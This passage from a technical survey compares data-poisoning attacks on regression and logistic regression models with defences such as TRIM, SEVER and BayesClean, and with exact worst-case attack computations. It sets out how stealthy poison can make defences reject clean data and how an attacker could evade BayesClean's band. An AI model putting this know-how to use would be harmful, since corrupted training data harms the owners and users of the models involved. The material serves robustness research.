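The new attack maximises a weighted combination of two goals, raising the validation error and keeping the poisoning points close to the model that clean data would produce. With a weight of 1 on damage, the attacker ignores detection and the points move to the extremes. A weight of 0.3 makes the attack less damaging but stealthier, and at 0.1 the points hardly stand out. The two quantities can differ greatly in size, so Carnerero-Cano and colleagues rescale both. Without rescaling, the points jump from obvious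 outliers to ordinary-looking ones when the weight changes.

The attacker does not know the defence and designs the poisoning points against an undefended model. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the attack on data about loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances. They poisoned up to 45% of the data and averaged the results over ten random splits. Each poisoning point replaced a clean one, so the owner also lost more genuine data as the poison fraction rose.

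Stealthier attacks do less damage to an undefended model, as expected, but they also defeat the defences. At a damage weight of 0.1, TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER mostly gave worse results than no defence. Even when the attacker ignored detection, some defences helped only at low poison fractions, for instance below 15%, and did harm at higher ones. Huber regression did badly on every data set except the appliances data. Results were similar for small neural networks, though on the loan data the defences performed worse for them than for linear models.

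The reason is much the same as for the loss filters in the SEVER experiments. When poison has smaller errors than some genuine records, a defence that removes the records with the largest errors removes those genuine records. In one of the 2026 illustrations, limiting the range of the poisoning responses was enough to make TRIM reject several clean points and none of the poison.

The settings exaggerate the problem at low poison fractions. Because the experiments went up to 45% poison, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set TRIM and SEVER to reject 40% of the data throughout. With 5% poison, each defence would therefore discard clean points amounting to at least 35% of the training set. Müller and colleagues had already shown that overestimating the poison fraction hurts TRIM. An owner with a better estimate would probably have lost less accuracy, though the experiments do not show how much less.

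For some regression problems, poison resembles clean data even if the attacker makes no effort to hide it. One example is the learned index, a database index that uses regression to predict a record's location from its key. The attacker can only add keys, and the most damaging ones lie right next to legitimate keys. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) notes that Huber regression and RANSAC have difficulty with such keys, and leaves a suitable defence to future work.

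### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also proposed a defence, BayesClean, that does not remove a fixed share of the data. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a range of plausible weights instead of a single best value. For an input $x$, the model predicts a response with mean $\mu(x)$ and variance

$$\sigma^2(x)=s^2+x^\top\Sigma\,x.$$

BayesClean estimates the noise variance $s^2$ from the training data, and the matrix $\Sigma$ measures how uncertain the weights still are. The method then rejects points whose responses fall too many standard deviations from $\mu(x)$.

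When poison contradicts the clean data, no single line fits both, and the estimate of $s^2$ rises. This widens the band of acceptable responses, so BayesClean is less likely to reject clean points just because the poison has shifted the model. TRIM, by contrast, removes the same number of points however widely the data scatter.

A synthetic example with one feature shows the difference. The clean responses follow $y=0.8x$ plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.2, and TRIM knows the exact number of poisoning points. Both defences work at a poison fraction of 20%. From about 24%, TRIM begins to keep poisoning points, while BayesClean still filters them out at 30%. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues believe that by then the poison has pulled the model so close to the poisoning points that clean points have errors just as large. The 24% threshold is specific to this example. TRIM's best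 subset was already wrong at 17% in the ten-point example above, where few clean points determined the slope.

On the four real data sets, BayesClean's advantage depended on the poison fraction.

| Poison fraction | TRIM, SEVER and Proda | BayesClean |
|---|---|---|
| Low | mostly perform well, less so against stealthy points | competitive, with no clear advantage |
| Above about 20–30% | lose effectiveness and can do harm | better than most, including against stealthy attacks |

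BayesClean therefore helps most at high poison fractions, which few earlier studies considered. The experiments give little reason to prefer it if an owner expects a few per cent of the data to be poisoned.

BayesClean's exact rule is also unclear. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe a band around the predicted mean, but their printed formula compares $|y|$ with $|\mu+c\sigma|$. If $y$ and $\mu$ are both positive, that test accepts any response below the prediction. The experiments used $c=0.5$, so if the code uses the band they describe, BayesClean rejected every point more than half a standard deviation from the predicted mean. For clean data with normal noise, that would be 62% of the points. TRIM and SEVER had to reject only 40%, so the number of discarded points alone could not explain BayesClean's better results.

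### What the owner must know in advance

Every one of these defences needs some information or setting that the poisoned data do not supply directly.

| Defence | What the owner must supply |
|---|---|
| Huber | the error size at which the loss becomes linear |
| RANSAC | a sample size and a limit on outliers |
| RONI | a validation sample, preferably clean |
| TRIM | the number of poisoning points |
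| iTrim | an upper limit on the poison fraction and a threshold for the change in loss |
| Proda | an upper limit on the poison fraction and a group size |
| SEVER | the share of points to remove and the number of rounds, or in theory a bound on the variance of clean gradients |
| DUTI | a small set of trusted examples |
| BayesClean | two thresholds, in standard deviations |

DUTI (Debugging Using Trusted Items), which Zhang, Zhu and Wright published in 2018, looks for the training points that most influence the error on the trusted examples. It did well in the 2026 comparison except on the Boston house prices, where it had only eight trusted examples for 13 features. That may be too few to reveal which training points are wrong.

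With a fixed threshold, the owner doesn't have to guess the poison fraction but still has to choose the threshold. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used the same BayesClean thresholds for every data set and poison fraction, which is some evidence that they don't need careful tuning. Their setting for Proda was much less suitable. Proda needs groups with more points than the data has features, and the four data sets have between 13 and 88 features, but they used groups of five to keep the computation manageable. Proda's poor results at high poison fractions may therefore be a poor guide to how it performs with large enough groups, although these would make it far too slow on the loan data.

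SEVER is the only newer defence whose original tests included an attack tuned against it. The stealthy attacker in BayesClean's tests did not know that BayesClean was in use. An attacker who knew this could estimate the width of BayesClean's band and place the poisoning points just inside it.

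## 2021 to 2026: gradient attacks compared with exact worst cases

Gradient ascent gives only a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do. To measure the gap between this bound and the worst case, researchers need either the best possible attack or an upper bound on the damage from any attack. Steinhardt and colleagues computed approximate upper bounds for classifiers trained on filtered data in 2017. Since 2021, optimisation researchers have tried to find the exact worst case for linear and logistic regression.

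A gradient attack can fall far short of the worst case even in a tiny problem. In the worked regression example, an attacker who started above the line did less than a tenth of the possible damage.

### Handing the whole problem to a solver

*Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization* (Şuvak, Anjos and colleagues, 2021) lets the attacker choose the features of added points to raise ridge regression's MSE on the clean training data. It replaces the training step with its optimality conditions, which become constraints in a single problem, so the solver chooses the poisoning points and the model's weights together. A gradient attack instead differentiates the same conditions and retrains after every step. Each poisoning point $x_k$ adds the term $(w^\top x_k)\,x_k$ to these conditions, which multiplies a weight by two features of the same point. All three are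 unknown, so the problem is not convex and is harder to solve.

Şuvak and colleagues used a commercial solver to generate all the poisoning points at once, and also tried an iterative version that determines only some of them in each round. On two realistic data sets, their attacks beat a benchmark algorithm from earlier work. The benchmark therefore had not found the worst case, but the comparison does not show how close the new attacks come to it.

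A ceiling requires a global method such as spatial branch and bound. The solver divides the permitted values into boxes. Within each box, it replaces every product of two unknowns with linear limits, which makes the problem convex and gives a ceiling for all attacks in that box. It discards boxes whose ceiling is below the value of the best attack found so far and splits the others. When the highest remaining ceiling equals that value, the best attack found is optimal. Replacing one product introduces an error of at most a quarter of the product of the widths of the two unknowns' ranges, so the ceiling is too loose to be useful when the ranges are wide, and there is no ceiling when they are infinite.

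*Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* derived limits on the learner's variables for this reason. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) say in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* that that paper's method could still solve only toy examples to global optimality.

Attacks with narrower goals can be solved exactly. *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2021) gives a closed-form solution for the single added point that best changes one chosen coefficient within an energy budget. If the attacker also wants the other coefficients to change as little as possible, the paper uses a semidefinite relaxation, which replaces the problem with a convex one over matrices.

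### Altered responses in the elastic net

Solla and Royset (2026), in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, developed a method for nested problems in general and used poisoning as one of three tests. Their attacker adds no points but changes the responses of existing ones by a vector $\delta$. The owner then trains an elastic net,

$$\min_w\ \lVert Xw-y-\delta\rVert_2^2+\lambda_1\lVert w\rVert_1+\tfrac12\lambda_2\lVert w\rVert_2^2,$$

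and the attacker maximises the error on 100 validation points, subject to $\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2\le100$.

The method keeps the training step and treats the trained weights as a function of $\delta$. This function has kinks wherever a feature enters or leaves the model. Solla and Royset therefore round off the absolute value near zero, much as the Huber loss does, and add a small extra ridge penalty. At each step they combine gradients from several random positions near the current $\delta$, so that one nearby kink does not send the search in a poor direction. They reduce the smoothing as the search proceeds. Under certain conditions the method converges to a stationary point, where no small move gives a first-order improvement, but this point may not be the global maximum.

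The main test used synthetic data with 100 training points and 50 features, and averaged the results over five instances.

| Method | Validation error | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 8.48 | – |
| Random search over 2,000 permitted changes | 11.3 | 26.2 |
| Gradient sampling, 5 gradients per step | 17.0 | 2.9 |
| Gradient sampling, 101 gradients per step | 16.8 | 34.3 |

The theory requires 101 gradients per step here, but five worked just as well. A common way to remove the absolute value is to split each weight into a positive and a negative part. A version that did this reached 16.0 to 16.1 and took longer. On separate test data, the attacks gave errors of about 13, compared with 10.7 for random search.

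Solla and Royset describe the permitted change as 3% of the magnitude of the responses. That percentage is a ratio of squared lengths, so a typical response may change by about 17% of its size. They did not compare their method with earlier gradient attacks. Their method also follows gradients to a stationary point, so the doubled error is another lower bound on the worst-case error.

Without the LASSO penalty, the worst case of this attack could be computed. Ridge weights are linear in the responses, so the validation error is quadratic in $\delta$, and maximising a quadratic over a ball is one of the few non-convex problems that can be solved exactly and efficiently. With the LASSO penalty, the weights follow a different linear formula for each combination of selected features and signs, and the number of combinations can be huge.

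### A search for global optima in logistic regression

Costa and colleagues tried to find the true worst case for logistic regression with a ridge penalty. Their attacker adds points whose labels alternate between the two classes, and controls only the points' features, each between 0 and 1. It chooses them to maximise the total logistic loss on the clean training data.

If the bias is treated as the weight of a constant feature, the optimality condition is

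$$2\lambda w=\sum_i\alpha_i y_i x_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\sigma(t_i),\qquad t_i=-y_i f(x_i),$$

where the sum covers clean and poisoned points. The number $\alpha_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label of point $i$. It has much the same role as a dual weight in an SVM.

The equations $\alpha_i=\sigma(t_i)$ are not convex, and there is one for every training point. Costa and colleagues replace them all with one convex inequality. Let $\phi(t)=\log(1+e^t)$ be the logistic loss and $\phi^*(\alpha)=\alpha\log\alpha+(1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha)$. For any $t$ and any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

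$$\phi(t)+\phi^*(\alpha)-\alpha t\ \ge\ 0,$$

with equality exactly when $\alpha=\sigma(t)$. Multiplying the optimality condition by $w$ gives $\sum_i\alpha_i t_i=-2\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$. The constraint

$$\sum_i\big[\phi(t_i)+\phi^*(\alpha_i)\big]+2\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2\ \le\ 0$$

therefore limits the sum of these non-negative gaps to zero. Every gap must then be zero, which restores all the original equations.

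The products $\alpha_k x_k$ for the poisoning points remain. Costa and colleagues treat each product as a new unknown, $h_k=\alpha_k x_k$, which makes the optimality condition linear. They also rewrite the attacker's objective in a concave form, which suits maximisation. Only one kind of non-convex constraint is left,

$$\alpha_k t_k=-y_k\,w^\top h_k,$$

once for each poisoning point. The smallest test problem, with three poisoning points and ten features, contains 33 products of unknowns. The largest, with 276 points and 58 features, contains about 16,000.

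With all weights at zero, each of the $N$ points has a loss of $\log2$. Training cannot raise this total, so the total loss after training, and hence the loss on the clean points, is at most $N\log2$. Costa and colleagues use a slightly tighter version of this bound.

They ran the open-source solver SCIP for an hour on each combination of eight data sets, four attack sizes, two versions of the problem and two sets of variable limits. None of the 128 runs proved an attack optimal. SCIP never improved on the simple upper bound with the direct version of the problem but always did with the new version, which still left a gap of 4% to 78% between the upper bound and the best known attack.

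The table below shows by what percentage the lowest ceiling from any run exceeds the highest loss any run achieved. It also shows how much test accuracy fell under a separate, faster attack. Each cell gives two figures, for added points equal to 5% and 20% of the number of clean points (poison fractions of about 5% and 17%).

| Data | Clean training examples | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Ceiling above best attack |
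|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 205 | 1.4 / 9.9 | 62% / 70% |
| Stock market direction | 375 | 1.2 / 0.3 | 4% / 16% |
| Glass fragments | 64 | 1.5 / 17.1 | 9% / 28% |
| Colleges | 234 | 14.4 / 18.5 | 23% / 27% |
| Orange juice brands | 321 | 3.5 / 9.3 | 20% / 32% |
| Banknotes | 412 | 13.2 / 28.7 | 18% / 26% |
| Radar returns | 106 | 2.7 / 9.9 | 18% / 23% |
| Spambase emails | 1,380 | 26.0 / 26.7 | 6% / 12% |

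The gaps are in training loss, not classification error. For the smaller attack size on the banknote data, the best attack gave an average loss of 0.51 per clean example, and the ceiling was 0.60. A model that gives every banknote a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. Poisoning hardly changed the stock market model's accuracy because the model was barely better than guessing even before the attack.

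On Spambase, accuracy stopped falling after the smallest attack, but the loss kept rising. An attacker who maximises loss may use extra poisoning points to make wrong predictions more confident instead of causing new errors.

The faster attack used a local solver from five random starts. It took less than a second on average for every data set except Spambase, where it took 8 to 68 seconds. On Spambase it reached an average loss of about 908 with the smallest attack and 998 with the largest, compared with 913 and 999 for the hour-long global runs. These averages cover different numbers of data splits, so small differences mean little, but the global search clearly did not find a much stronger attack. The direct formulation, run with the tighter limits, also came within about 0.02 of the highest known loss on every problem.

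This agreement suggests that the local attacks may be close to optimal and that much of the gap comes from loose ceilings. It does not prove this, because several searches can miss the same better attack. Tightening the limits on the weights barely improved the new formulation's ceilings, since the solver still had to consider almost every value of $\alpha_k$ between 0 and 1. Costa and colleagues did not run the earlier attacks that retrain the model after each gradient step, so they did not measure how far those attacks fall short.

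### Exact attacks on a learned index

The clearest comparison with true optima comes from attacks on learned database indexes. The model here is a line fitted to predict each key's rank (its position in sorted order), which amounts to fitting the keys' cumulative distribution function. The attacker adds whole-number keys between the smallest and largest existing ones, without duplicates. Each new key raises the rank of every larger key by one, so the attacker also changes other points' responses. The attacker tries to maximize the MSE on all the keys, including the added ones.

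*Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* proves that if adding a single key can raise the MSE, the most damaging key to add lies next to an existing one. Moving the new key between two neighbouring keys changes no ranks. Within that interval, the MSE of the refitted line rises, falls, or falls and then rises, so its highest value is at one end. Gradient ascent would move to an end of the interval it started in and stop there. Checking both ends of every interval finds the most damaging key in time proportional to the number of keys.

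The existing attack for several keys is greedy. It adds the best single key, then the best next one, and never moves earlier keys. Its inventors had found no case where this missed the optimum, but the 2026 analysis gives such a case, with the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39.

| Added keys | MSE |
|---|---|
| none | 0.128 |
| 12 (best single key) | 0.298 |
| 12 and 10 (greedy) | 0.560 |
| 37 and 38 (optimal pair) | 0.602 |

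The best pair does not contain the best single key, so the greedy attack cannot reach it.

A second theorem is that every added key in an optimal attack is next to an existing key or connected to one by an unbroken run of other added keys. With 50 keys spread over a range of 1,000 and five to add, this reduces the number of sets to check from about 6 trillion to at most about 88 million. This made it feasible to compute exact optima for 3,000 small cases, with 50 keys and up to five additions. The greedy attack achieved at least 93.3% of the optimal MSE in every case.

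For larger sets, they compute a ceiling by allowing duplicate keys and exchanging the order of a maximum and a minimum, much as Steinhardt and colleagues did for classifiers. With 1,000 keys, the ceiling was on average 3% and at most 25% above the greedy result. When they varied the number of keys, the greedy attack fell as low as 64% of the ceiling in one case. Two of their methods computed the ceiling in no more than 0.003 seconds.

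They also found a better attack, which places keys next to the smallest key, next to the largest key, and in one block between them. It matched the exact optimum in all 3,000 small cases, although they constructed other examples where it did not. With 1,000 keys, it produced up to 1.16 times the greedy attack's MSE.

The analysis compares greedy attacks with exact ones and does not test gradient ascent. The greedy attacks fall only slightly short, but that result depends on the data having only one feature, which lets the attacker list every promising position. Listing them all is impossible for an email with 57 features or a house with 275.

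### Reading the earlier damage figures

The damage achieved by gradient ascent is a lower bound on the worst case. If an attack does little harm, either the model is robust or the search stopped before finding a stronger attack. In the 2018 study, the loan data looked much harder to poison than the house data, but nobody has computed an upper bound on the damage for either.

At least one early gradient attack must have fallen further short of the worst case than the greedy attack did in the small index cases. On PDF files, random corner points did 40% more damage to ridge regression than Jagielski and colleagues' gradient attacks, so those attacks did at most 71% of the worst-case damage.

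No general factor converts the old figures into worst cases, and none of these exact or global studies reran the 2012 SVM attack or the 2015 feature-selection attack on its original data. Small differences between learners are also uncertain, such as LASSO doing slightly worse than ridge in the PDF experiment, because gradient ascent may have come closer to the optimum for one learner than for the other.

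Even a proven optimum would apply only to the attacker it was computed for. Costa and colleagues fixed the labels and the penalty in advance, so an attacker who could choose the labels might exceed their upper bounds.
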